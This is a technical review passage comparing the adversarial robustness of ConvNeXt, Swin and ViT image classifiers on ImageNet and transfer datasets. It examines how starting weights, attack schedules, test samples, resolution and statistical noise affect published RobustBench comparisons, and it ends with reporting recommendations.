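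The evidence for small kernels is mixed. In ConvNeXt-T, narrowing the first convolution from 7 by 7 to 5 by 5 raised the ℓ2 score from 38.8% to 44.2%, and narrowing it to 3 by 3 raised it to 47.8%. But the 5 by 5 and 3 by 3 designs scored about the same when both were first trained without attacks, and the stem that doubled ViT-S's ℓ1 score uses 7 by 7 kernels.

### Starting weights and unseen attacks

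A clean checkpoint can provide some of the same gain in ℓ2 robustness as a stem. In the 50-epoch runs with basic augmentation, a checkpoint raised the plain ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 score from 28.9% to 42.4%. A stem alone raised it to 40.2%, and using both did no better than the checkpoint alone. Heavy augmentation then lowered the ℓ2 score by 4.3 points without a stem and raised it by 5.4 points with one.

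A recipe that improves the ℓ∞ score can also make a network worse against other attacks. The ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues and the 300-epoch version from Singh and colleagues are an example:

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, random weights, light recipe | 44.4% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, clean checkpoint, heavy augmentation | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |

The second network would rank higher in RobustBench, but it is about seven points worse under both other limits. The same reversal occurs between the DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues, which was trained from random weights, and the plain ViT-S, which started from a checkpoint. The checkpoint may not be the cause, because these pairs differ in several parts of the training recipe and random weights gave poor ℓ2 scores in the 50-epoch runs.

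### Forty pre-trained networks on six small datasets

The 40 networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* come from 19 architectures with 5 million to 90 million weights. The datasets cover everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite views of land, and each has 1,020 to 6,922 training images.

Two loss functions compete. One is the usual adversarial training loss. The other, TRADES, is

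L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

CE is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image x. KL measures how far the network's predicted probabilities for the attacked image x′ differ from those for x. The weight β is 1 here. TRADES trains the network to classify the original image correctly and to give nearly the same output after the attack.

There are also three ways to fine-tune, meaning to continue training on the new dataset: updating all weights for 50 epochs or for 5, or updating only a new last layer for 50 epochs (linear probing). Combining every network, loss, method and dataset gives 1,440 configurations. Each was tested on five kinds of input: unaltered images, images attacked under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits above, and images with common corruptions such as blur and snow. Only one of AutoAttack's four attacks seems to have been used on each test image, in rotation, so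 the scores are probably higher than a full AutoAttack run would give.

To combine the results, the study treats each pair of dataset and test as a voter that ranks all 80 combinations of network and loss. The Borda score adds up how many places each combination finished above last:

B(i) = Σᵥ ( mᵥ − rankᵥ(i) )

The last rank, mᵥ, is 80 when there are no ties. With 30 voters, a combination that always came first would score 2,370. The winner after 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-22k with labels and fine-tuned with TRADES, scored 2,281. A second measure is the sum of the 30 accuracies, which can be divided by 30 to give their average.

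### Where Swin finished

A convolutional network came first on every dataset. But the study's large convolutional group consists entirely of ConvNeXt-B, with seven kinds of pre-training, while eight of the ten large attention networks are ViT-Bs. The comparison is therefore mostly between a hierarchical network and an isotropic one. The individual results, here after 50 epochs with TRADES, separate Swin from ViT:

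| Network | Pre-training | Borda place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | 1 | 66.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 5 | 56.7% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 8 | 60.2% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 57 | 25.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-1k | 15 | 52.0% |
| Swin-T | ImageNet-1k | 39 | 33.3% |
| ViT-S | ImageNet-1k | 66 | 30.5% |

When pre-trained on the same sequence of datasets, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B earn nearly the same number of Borda points (1,990 and 2,001), and Swin-B has the higher average. ViT-B is far behind both. At the smaller size, ConvNeXt-T is clearly ahead of Swin-T. These results fit the ImageNet evidence that stages matter more than attention, although Swin looks weaker at small sizes here.

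Pre-training can still matter more than architecture. EVA-02-B, an isotropic transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-22k by filling in hidden parts of images, ranked sixth, just ahead of Swin-B. The ViT-B checkpoints ranked from 22nd to 79th.

The networks ranked fairly similarly across the five tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 overall, 0.85 among large networks and 0.61 among small ones. These results look more reassuring than those on ImageNet, but the correlation could be much lower among a few strong networks, because many of the 80 combinations barely learned their task and a network that fails one test tends to fail them all.

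### Robust checkpoints when computation is scarce

Robust checkpoints took the top four places in the Borda ranking after only five epochs, and the top eight with linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust checkpoint ranked ninth.

Borda rankings can mislead when most networks do badly. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, ranked ninth with an average accuracy of 3.3%, while Swin-B ranked eleventh with 26.7%. By average accuracy, Swin-B, which had no robust pre-training, was third in linear probing and second after five epochs, so robust checkpoints have a smaller advantage by this measure. All these averages are low compared with the 66.0% that the best network reached with full fine-tuning.

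After 50 epochs with TRADES, the effect of robust pre-training on ImageNet-1k varied across three architectures. It made almost no difference to ConvNeXt-B, which averaged 55.4% from a robust checkpoint and 54.7% from a clean one. It raised DeiT-S's average from 22.9% to 44.0%, but ViT-B averaged lower from a robust checkpoint (30.9%) than from a clean one (41.7%).

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares groups using Welch's analysis of variance, which tests whether their means differ without assuming that their scores vary equally. It then uses Tukey's test, which does assume equal variation, to identify which pairs of groups differ at a lenient 90% confidence level. Twenty networks had ordinary supervised pre-training, but only five had robust pre-training, and none of those five was a Swin, so a group's average depends heavily on which architectures are in it.

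The study's recommendation to change the loss between robust pre-training and fine-tuning has a similar weakness. It is based on the fact that five of the six best results with robust checkpoints did so. But all five checkpoints came from ordinary adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant using TRADES, which did better overall anyway.

The small datasets limit how far these results apply to ImageNet, and no network has more than 90 million weights, less than half as many as Swin-L. Each configuration also got the same 140 minutes for tuning, so slow networks could try fewer settings.

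### Whether a robust checkpoint is necessary

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, argue that robustness on a new dataset requires a robust checkpoint. They fine-tuned ViT-B and Swin-B with adversarial training at 8/255, using robust checkpoints from Liu, Dong and colleagues. With all weights trainable, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was:

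| Network | Starting weights | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Clean, ImageNet-1k | 51.8% | 34.8% |
| Swin-B | Robust, ImageNet-1k | 59.1% | 49.1% |
| ViT-B | Clean, ImageNet-1k | 50.5% | 25.9% |
| ViT-B | Image-text, CLIP | 45.3% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B | Robust, ImageNet-1k | 51.6% | 36.7% |

Robust checkpoints did best in every case, and CLIP's much larger training set didn't make up for the lack of adversarial attacks in its pre-training. Swin-B also still outperformed ViT-B when both started from either kind of ImageNet weights.

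The difference was much larger when most weights stayed fixed. Linear probing from a clean checkpoint never reached 2% robust accuracy, because a new last layer can't repair features that an attacker can easily change. From the robust Swin-B, linear probing reached 54.5% on Caltech-256, better than fine-tuning the whole network. Even with no attacks during fine-tuning, linear probing kept 47.1%, while fine-tuning all weights left 0.2%. The robustness is in the features, and ordinary training of those features quickly destroys it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that robustness can carry over to new tasks with fixed weights, though only for simplified transformers and artificial data.

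Hua and colleagues use this to improve full fine-tuning. They first train only the last layer against attacks, then the whole network, so that a randomly initialized last layer doesn't disturb the robust features early in training. This raised the Swin-B's average accuracy under AutoAttack across five datasets from 48.3% to 57.0%.

Most of that gain came from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-1k has classes for the same breeds, so the checkpoint's training data may have included many of the test images with their labels. The average gain on the other four datasets was about three points.

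### Raising the attack strength gradually

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) suggests that clean checkpoints often do badly because the attacks start too early in fine-tuning. With attacks of 4/255 from the first epoch, a clean Swin-B began learning to classify Caltech-256 images after about 10 epochs, car models after 25, and aircraft after more than 30. Networks that took longer to start learning ended up worse.

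Their remedy changes the limit during the 50 epochs of training:

- before epoch 12, there is no attack
- from epoch 12 to 37, the limit at epoch t is (t − 12)/25 · 4/255
- after that, it stays at 4/255

At epoch 22, for example, the attacker may change each value by 1.6/255. These are the average robust accuracies on five datasets, under a ten-step Auto-PGD attack at 4/255:

| Clean checkpoint | Fixed limit | Rising limit |
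|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 14.4% | 49.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 37.6% | 45.7% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 5.7% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 17.0% | 20.1% |

The two CLIP networks ranked last when the attack limit was fixed, but when it rose during training, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B came first and the CLIP ViT-B nearly caught up with Swin-B. Full-strength attacks in the first epochs could explain part of CLIP's poor results elsewhere, including the ViT-B that finished below one trained from random weights on ImageNet. They could also have affected the ranking in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which used a fixed limit.

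Robust accuracy rose on average, but in 9 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset it was higher with the fixed limit, usually on datasets where the network had adapted well anyway. Clean accuracy rose in all 30.

The gradual increase was essential for Swin-B on cars. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained it without attacks for 12 epochs and then switched straight to attacks at 4/255, its clean accuracy fell to 1.9% and its robust accuracy to 1.4%, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% with the gradual increase. An abrupt switch had worked in the *Ignition Phase* experiments on CIFAR-10, where the networks started from random weights, so the problem may be specific to fine-tuning.

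Robust checkpoints keep an advantage in most of the tests. The robust Swin-B reached 56.5% on aircraft and 60.1% on cars, against 32.0% and 43.2% for the clean Swin-B with a rising limit. But a robust checkpoint is not always necessary. On cars, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B reached 74.1%, against 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt-B.

All these tests assume an attacker who knows the finished network. Attackers can also build adversarial images on a public checkpoint and use them against networks fine-tuned from it, a risk that *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) addresses.

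### How an ImageNet lead transfers

The robust checkpoints in the fine-tuning experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues came from Liu, Dong and colleagues, so their ImageNet scores can be set beside their scores on new tasks. All four networks trained on the new datasets with a fixed limit of 4/255:

| Robust checkpoint | ImageNet | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 57.3% | 56.5% | 60.1% |
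| ConvNeXt-B | 56.8% | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.1% | 41.8% | 45.8% |

ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, the two hierarchical networks that lead on ImageNet, also lead on the new datasets, but ConvNeXt-B is now 5.5 and 8.3 points ahead of Swin-B. ResNet-50 is much closer to ViT-B than it is on ImageNet. The attacks on the new datasets were weaker than AutoAttack, although the two tests differed by little more than a point on a Swin-B trained with a rising limit.

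It is also unclear which weights the robust Swin-B started from. Ngnawé and colleagues list it as pre-trained on ImageNet-22k and the robust ConvNeXt-B as pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k, but the published accuracies suggest that the Swin-B began from random weights. If their list is right, Swin-B fell behind ConvNeXt-B on both new tasks even though it was pre-trained on more data.

Leads can also disappear when the new images differ more from ImageNet's. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on ImageNet at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem led a small XCiT by 4.6 points on ImageNet and by 3.0 points on Flowers-102, whose photographs are about as large. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two were within 0.2 points of each other. The larger ConvNeXt-B led XCiT-L by 4.5 points on ImageNet but was 0.8 points behind it on CIFAR-100.

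## When two published robustness results can be compared

Singh and colleagues present the 50.2% robust accuracy of their best small ConvNeXt as a 5.8-point improvement over the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues. This is correct for the two finished networks, but it doesn't show that the newer recipe adds 5.8 points, because the newer network also has a convolutional stem and had 1,200 passes per image of adversarial training, against 220 for the older one. Since both networks are ConvNeXts, the result is also no evidence that ConvNeXt is better than any other architecture.

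### Networks, training methods and architectures

Readers use robustness results to choose a released network, a training method, or an architecture. The conditions for a fair comparison depend on which of these they are choosing.

| Question | What must be equal | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which released network is more robust? | Threat model, attack and test images | Can differ freely |
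| Which training method is better? | The same test, plus architecture, data and computation | Must be identical, unless they are part of the method |
| Which architecture is better? | The same test, plus data, network size and quality of training | Should be of the same kind, but can't be identical |

Someone who wants to download the more robust of two networks can ignore their training history, unless a checkpoint's training data included copies of the test images. Its score would then overstate its robustness on new images. A Swin-L is no less robust for having started from ImageNet-21k weights.

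To compare training methods, researchers need to change one thing at a time. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T twice from a clean checkpoint, with the same augmentation and number of epochs, and changed only the training attack. Two steps of Auto-PGD gave 46.5% robust accuracy, and two steps of ordinary PGD gave 45.4%. Clean accuracy was lower with Auto-PGD, at 71.0% compared with 72.8%. If a method includes its own pre-training, as MIMIR does, the starting weights have to differ, but the comparison should then include the computation used to produce them.

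Architectures are the hardest to compare, because a ViT can't load a ConvNeXt's weights. Researchers can only give both networks the same kind of starting weights, and "clean ImageNet-1k checkpoints" can come from quite different training recipes. Most of Singh and colleagues' checkpoints came from ordinary training with heavy augmentation, but the one for their medium-sized ViT came from a recipe with only three augmentations. Random initialisation doesn't make the comparison equal either, because it puts isotropic networks, which are harder to train, at a disadvantage.

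### The spread within Swin-B and ViT-B

Published scores for a single architecture vary enormously. This table lists plain Swin-B and ViT-B networks, all attacked with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Trained by | Starting weights | Epochs | Attack steps | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | Clean, ImageNet-1k by default | 10 | 5 | Not reported | 37.91% |
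| Swin-B | *EasyRobust* | Not reported | 90 | 3 | 5,000 | 48.10% |
| Swin-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Probably random | 300 | 3 | 5,000 | 56.16% |
| Swin-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Clean, ImageNet-21k | Not reported | 3 | 1,000 | 57.4% |
| ViT-B | Mo and colleagues | Clean, ImageNet-1k by default | 10 | 5 | Not reported | 28.81% |
| ViT-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Image-text, CLIP | Not reported | 3 | 1,000 | 42.8% |
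| ViT-B | *EasyRobust* | Not reported | 90 | 3 | 5,000 | 43.02% |
| ViT-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Random | 300 | 3 | 1,000 | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | Clean, ImageNet-1k | 50 | 2 | 5,000 | 50.02% |
| ViT-B | Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal | Apparently random | 300 | 2 | Not reported | 53.50% |

The *EasyRobust* scores, epochs and attack steps come from Singh and colleagues, who tested those networks themselves. They couldn't test the ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal because its weights are not available, so its score of 53.50% must come from the original paper.

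Swin-B's scores span more than 19 points and ViT-B's almost 25. When one group trained both architectures the same way, Swin-B led by only 5 to 9 points. A reader who compares a Swin-B score from one study with a ViT-B score from another could therefore find Swin-B more than 28 points ahead (57.4% against 28.81%) or more than 15 points behind (37.91% against 53.50%).

Longer training generally goes with higher scores, but not always. The ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs beats the *EasyRobust* version by 7 points, even though the *EasyRobust* model was trained for 90 epochs with three attack steps instead of two. Singh and colleagues started from a clean checkpoint and used heavy augmentation, either of which may have helped. Nobody can say how much the checkpoint contributed without knowing the *EasyRobust* model's starting weights.

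An architecture and a paper's name may also not be enough to identify a network. *EasyRobust* reports 47.42% for its Swin-B, while Singh and colleagues list 48.10%, a difference of 34 images on the same 5,000. The two papers agree to within one image on EasyRobust's ViT-B and ResNet-101, so the Swin-B figures probably come from different weights or different image preparation. The training length is also uncertain, because EasyRobust's basic schedule for transformers is 300 epochs, not 90. The ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues is an older case, with 34.96% in RobustBench and 33.18% in Singh and colleagues' table.

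Mo and colleagues don't state how many ImageNet images they tested, but they can't have used RobustBench's sample of 5,000. Every score on that sample is a multiple of 0.02 points, and their scores include 37.91% and 28.81%. Their claim to a new record therefore compares scores from different sets of images, 38.61% for their improved Swin-B and RobustBench's 38.14% for a WideResNet-50-2. When RobustBench tested the Swin-B they submitted, it scored 38.30%, which cut the lead from 0.47 points to 0.16, or eight images.

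### How much of a difference is chance

The Swin-L of Liu, Dong and colleagues scores 62.3% on their own 1,000 images and 59.56% on RobustBench's 5,000. If p is the robust accuracy and n the number of randomly chosen test images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of the score is √(0.623 × 0.377 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, for the smaller sample and 0.7 points for the larger. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.5² + 0.7²), or about 1.7 points. The observed difference of 2.7 points is 1.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in ten.

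Results from other networks show that the smaller sample is probably a little easier. Nine networks (two Swins, two ConvNeXts, three XCiTs, and the ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 of Salman and colleagues) have scores on both samples. All nine score higher on the 1,000 images, by 1.0 to 3.6 points (1.9 on average). Clean accuracy was also higher on the 1,000 images for 17 of the 19 adversarially trained networks that Liu, Dong and colleagues tested on both those images and the full validation set.

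This matters when comparing scores from different studies. In the table above, the ViT-B that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained for 300 epochs from random weights seems level with the ViT-B trained for 50 epochs from a clean checkpoint (49.7% and 50.02%). If the easier sample also raised the first network's score by about two points, that network is really about two points behind. But the benefit varied too much between networks to correct for reliably, so the only good solution is to test both on the same images.

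Using the same images also makes the comparison more precise. On most images, both networks are right or both are wrong, and these images don't affect the difference between their scores. If network A alone is correct on b images and network B alone on c, then A leads by b − c images, with a standard error of about √(b + c) images.

For example, Swin-L leads the ConvNeXt-L from the same study by 54 images in RobustBench. If 400 images are classified correctly by only one of the two networks, the standard error of the lead is about 20 images, so the lead is 2.7 standard errors. Treating the scores as coming from separate samples would give a standard error of about 49 images, and the lead would be only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be noise.

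The published percentages don't show how many images two networks disagree on, but they can be used to calculate one network's lead in images. A lead of d images is more than two standard errors only if the networks disagree on fewer than about d²/4 images.

| Networks in RobustBench | Lead | Disagreements must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L over ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 93 images | 2,160 |
| Swin-L over ConvNeXt-L | 54 images | 730 |
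| Swin-B over ConvNeXt-B | 17 images | 72 |
| MIMIR Swin-L over the older Swin-L | 6 images | 9 |
| Swin-B over ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 1 image | Impossible |

The scores in the last row, 56.16% and 56.14%, differ by one image. A one-image lead can never count as evidence, because the two networks must disagree on at least one image to produce it. The six-image lead at the top of the ranking would count only if two separately trained Swin-Ls disagreed on fewer than nine of the 5,000 images, which is very unlikely.

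These calculations account for chance in the choice of test images but not in training. Training again with a different random seed would give slightly different weights and a slightly different score. Few groups repeat their ImageNet runs, because each run takes so much compute. Singh and colleagues used around 20,000 GPU hours for their study, and Mo and colleagues state that they report no error bars.

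Choosing which weights to keep can also raise a score. Singh and colleagues saved weights throughout training and kept the most robust, but they chose them using 4,000 validation images that don't overlap with the 5,000 RobustBench uses for testing. Choosing on the test images would have favoured weights that happened to do well on those images.

### Different attacks and different image sizes

A score from a weaker attack isn't comparable with one from AutoAttack. For some experiments, Singh and colleagues ran only the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which they estimate differs from the full AutoAttack by one to two points. That difference is larger than most gaps near the top of RobustBench.

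Using plain PGD instead of AutoAttack can even change which network ranks higher. In tests by Liu, Dong and colleagues, XCiT-L scored 57.1% under a 100-step PGD attack, just above ConvNeXt-S at 56.9%, but under AutoAttack XCiT-L scored 49.6% and ConvNeXt-S 54.3%. The PGD result was already suspect because XCiT-L had scored lower, at 55.7%, under a one-step attack. A 100-step attack that does less damage than a one-step attack has probably not worked properly.

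The perturbation limit matters in the same way. Liu, Dong and colleagues compare their own ResNet-152 with an older one that was trained at a limit larger than 4/255. The older network scored 41.0% at 4/255, against 46.7% for theirs, but was more accurate at 8/255. They therefore plot accuracy over a range of limits. They also attribute a disagreement among earlier studies, over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, to the use of different limits.

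Image size is a less obvious difference, because RobustBench fixes the perturbation limit but not the resolution. Singh and colleagues trained eight networks on 224-pixel images and then tested them at other sizes, without further training:

| Network | Robust accuracy at 224 pixels | Best size | Robust accuracy at best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 256 | 49.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 49.5% | 288 | 50.8% |
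| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% | 288 | 46.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 45.9% | 288 | 48.1% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 256 | 44.2% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 48.1% | 288 | 49.3% |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 54.7% | 256 | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 56.1% | 256 | 57.3% |

All eight improved, but by different amounts, so the choice of resolution can affect a comparison of architectures. The plain isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S score almost the same at 224 pixels, but the isotropic ConvNeXt is 2.2 points ahead when each uses its best resolution.

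The effect is also large enough to change the RobustBench rankings. At 256 pixels, the ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem would go from one image behind Swin-B to more than a point ahead. But the comparison would be unfair unless Swin-B were also tested on larger images, which Singh and colleagues didn't do. Larger images also take more compute to process, since a 256-pixel image has 31% more pixels than a 224-pixel one, and a 288-pixel image has 65% more.

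The gain from higher resolution depends on the perturbation limit. At 8/255, the same ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy rose from 30.4% to 31.0% at 256 pixels but fell to 27.9% at 320. With a larger limit, the extra pixels help the attacker more than the network.

### Identical recipes or the best recipe for each

Researchers disagree about how to train networks to compare their architectures. Tang and colleagues (2021) used aligned training settings for the networks in their RobustART benchmark. The argument for this is that if two networks have the same augmentation, optimiser and schedule, none of these can explain a difference between them. Aligned settings also prevent researchers from spending more effort on the architecture they prefer.

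Liu, Dong and colleagues reject aligned settings for ARES-Bench, their own benchmark, because these produce networks well below the state of the art. A difference between two poorly trained networks may vanish once both are trained well. They instead look for settings that make each network as robust as possible.

An experiment by Mo and colleagues illustrates the problem with identical recipes. They trained ViT-B and Swin-B on Imagenette with two optimisers, AdamW and SGD, and two learning-rate schedules, one cyclic and one that lowers the rate in steps. Both networks started from clean ImageNet-1k weights.

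| Optimiser and schedule | ViT-B | Swin-B | Swin-B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 66.8% | 72.4% | 5.6 |
| AdamW, steps | 59.4% | 10.0% | −49.4 |
| SGD, cyclic | 66.6% | 74.4% | 7.8 |
| SGD, steps | 67.0% | 74.6% | 7.6 |

Each row compares architectures trained with the same recipe. A researcher who had tried only AdamW with steps would have found ViT-B far better, because Swin-B's training had collapsed to the level of guessing. A failure this complete is easy to spot, but a recipe that lowers one architecture's score by three points is much harder to notice and would bias the result in the same way.

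But how close a study gets to the best recipe for each architecture depends on how well it searches. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested augmentation, regularisation and weight averaging on Swin-S, then used nearly the same settings for ViT and ConvNeXt. Their separate recipe for ResNets doesn't seem to have been good, since their ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 both scored lower than the older versions from Salman and colleagues. ARES-Bench therefore comes fairly close to the best recipe for Swin, but not for every architecture.

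*A Guide to Robust Generalization* criticises earlier benchmarks for using one combination of settings for every network, and instead tunes each network separately within a fixed time. Equal tuning effort is probably the fairest condition for comparing architectures, because it allows recipes to differ without letting researchers favour one architecture. A single ImageNet run can take weeks of GPU time, but trying even three or four recipes for each architecture would show whether a result depends on one setting.

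Researchers should include starting weights among the settings they vary, because testing only one choice can't show whether the ranking of architectures depends on it. With convolutional stems and basic augmentation, switching from random weights to clean checkpoints was enough to put ViT-S ahead of ConvNeXt-T.

### The missing ordinary network

Robustness papers usually report the clean accuracy of a robust network but not that of an ordinary network with the same design. A reader who sees 78% clean accuracy can't tell whether adversarial training cost two points or ten. *VanillaBench* calculates this cost for 186 networks in RobustBench, using

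Δ = clean accuracy of the robust network − clean accuracy of an ordinary network

For the 30 ImageNet networks, the average difference depends heavily on which ordinary network each is compared with. It is −17.9 points against the best ordinary network on record, −9.5 against the median one and −8.5 against one with the same or a closely related architecture. The last figure is the most useful for judging adversarial training, since the first also includes the effect of years of progress in architecture and data.

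Even a baseline with a matching architecture can mislead if it ignores starting weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracy on all 50,000 validation images for ordinary networks with and without ImageNet-21k pre-training:

| Architecture | Adversarially trained | Ordinary, ImageNet-1k only | Ordinary, ImageNet-21k first | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 73.4% | 75.8% | 84.6% | 2.4 or 11.2 |
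| Swin-B | 76.8% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 6.6 or 8.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.1% | 83.8% | 85.8% | 6.7 or 8.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 84.3% | 86.6% | 6.2 or 8.5 |
| Swin-L | 78.7% | Not tested | 86.3% | 7.6 |

ViT-B has either the smallest or the largest loss of clean accuracy of any network here, depending on which of the two baselines is used. The 75.8% baseline is weak, since the much smaller DeiT-S reaches about 80% with its standard training recipe. A baseline should therefore match the robust network's training data and training quality as well as its architecture.

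*VanillaBench* has a similar problem with extra data. It lists CoCa's 91.0% as the best ordinary ImageNet result both with and without extra training data. CoCa was trained on huge collections of images outside ImageNet, so it doesn't belong in the category without extra data. *VanillaBench* took the extra-data label from the website Papers with Code and warns that the label may be unreliable.

These faults don't weaken the main recommendation that robustness papers should report an ordinary baseline. This takes almost no extra work for a study that starts from a clean checkpoint, because the checkpoint is itself an ordinary network with the right architecture. The researchers only need to report its clean accuracy.

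### How later papers describe starting weights

Readers often learn about a network from a later paper's table, and these tables are not always right about starting weights.

| Later paper | Its description | Evidence from the earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | The benchmark of Shao and colleagues trained from scratch | It included a ViT-S pre-trained on ImageNet-21k |
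| Ngnawé and colleagues | The robust Swin-B was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k | Its accuracy matches the Swin-B trained from random weights |
| Wang and co-authors | The robust Swin-L had no pre-training | Not stated, but indirect evidence favours ImageNet-21k |
| *VanillaBench* | 29 of 30 ImageNet networks used no extra data | Doubtful if Swin-L began from ImageNet-21k |

The first description is wrong for at least one network, and the second is probably wrong. The original paper doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the other two are right. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also describes a 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues as training from scratch. If this is ARES-Bench, the description leaves out its experiments with ImageNet-21k, SimMIM and CLIP weights.

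Later papers also contain mistakes about things other than starting weights. Singh and colleagues write that the study by Mo and colleagues covers only CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but that study's appendix includes the ten-epoch ImageNet runs. *VanillaBench* lists the MeanSparse Swin-L at 62.12% and calls it the best ImageNet network, while RobustBench's table ranks it third, at 58.92%. The higher figure may come from plain AutoAttack and the lower one from a stronger attack.

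Most of these errors would be harder to make if RobustBench recorded the starting weights for each entry. Until it does, a later paper's description of those weights is weak evidence unless it names the checkpoint or cites the original paper's code.

### A worked comparison: Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L with a stem

RobustBench ranks Liu, Dong and colleagues' Swin-L second and Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, which has a convolutional stem, seventh. Both models have just under 200 million weights.

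| | Swin-L | ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 59.56% | 57.70% |
| Clean accuracy | 78.92% | 77.00% |
| Starting weights | Not stated, probably clean ImageNet-21k | Not in the paper, which uses clean ImageNet-1k for its main networks |
| Adversarial epochs | Not stated, 300 without pre-training | Not in the paper, 250 for the base size |
| Attack steps | 3 | Not in the paper, 2 or 3 for the base size |

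The entries for ConvNeXt-L are vague because the paper's largest ConvNeXt is the base size. The authors evidently trained the larger one separately.

Swin-L is the more robust of the two released networks under the standard threat model, leading by 1.86 points, or 93 images. For this lead to fall within two standard errors, the networks would have to disagree on at least about 2,160 images. They would disagree on about 2,430 if their errors were independent, so the lead could be noise only if their errors were nearly independent. In practice, robust networks tend to fail on many of the same images.

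Most of Swin-L's lead over ConvNeXt-L in robust accuracy comes from its higher clean accuracy. Under attack, 75.5% of Swin-L's correct answers stay correct, compared with 74.9% of ConvNeXt-L's. If ConvNeXt-L had Swin-L's clean accuracy and 74.9% of its correct answers still stayed correct under attack, its robust accuracy would be 59.1%, and the gap would shrink to about 0.4 points. The ranking covers only ℓ∞ attacks, so a user who cares about other kinds of attack would need further tests.

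The result doesn't show which training method is better, because the architectures differ. The two ConvNeXt-Ls are a closer comparison, and the one from Liu, Dong and colleagues leads by 0.78 points (39 images). At the base size, the order is reversed and the ConvNeXt-B with a stem leads by 0.32 points (16 images). Both comparisons mix the effect of the stem with that of the recipe, so neither method has a clear advantage.

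The two networks also don't show that Swin is a better architecture than ConvNeXt. Of the 1.86-point gap, 0.78 points are the difference between two ConvNeXt-Ls, so they can't come from Swin's design. The other 1.08 points are the difference between Swin-L and the ConvNeXt-L in the same study, which had the same basic settings but possibly different starting weights. Testing whether the architecture is responsible would require training both networks from clean ImageNet-1k checkpoints and again from clean ImageNet-21k checkpoints, with equal tuning effort for each.

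### What a study should report

Much of the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from missing details that the researchers already had. A study of robust ImageNet networks should report:

- the exact starting checkpoint, the images and labels behind it, and any layers that began from random weights (Singh and colleagues list the file name of nearly every checkpoint they used)
- the clean accuracy of that checkpoint, or of a well-trained ordinary network if training began from random weights
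- the adversarial epochs, attack steps and perturbation limit, with the total number of passes per image including pre-training
- the augmentation, optimiser and regularisation, and how many settings the researchers tried for each architecture
- the test images, their resolution and preparation, and the version of AutoAttack
- a list of which images the network classified correctly under attack, so that others can make paired comparisons
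- how the researchers chose the final weights, and how many times they repeated the training
- a permanent link to the released weights, with a separate name for each version
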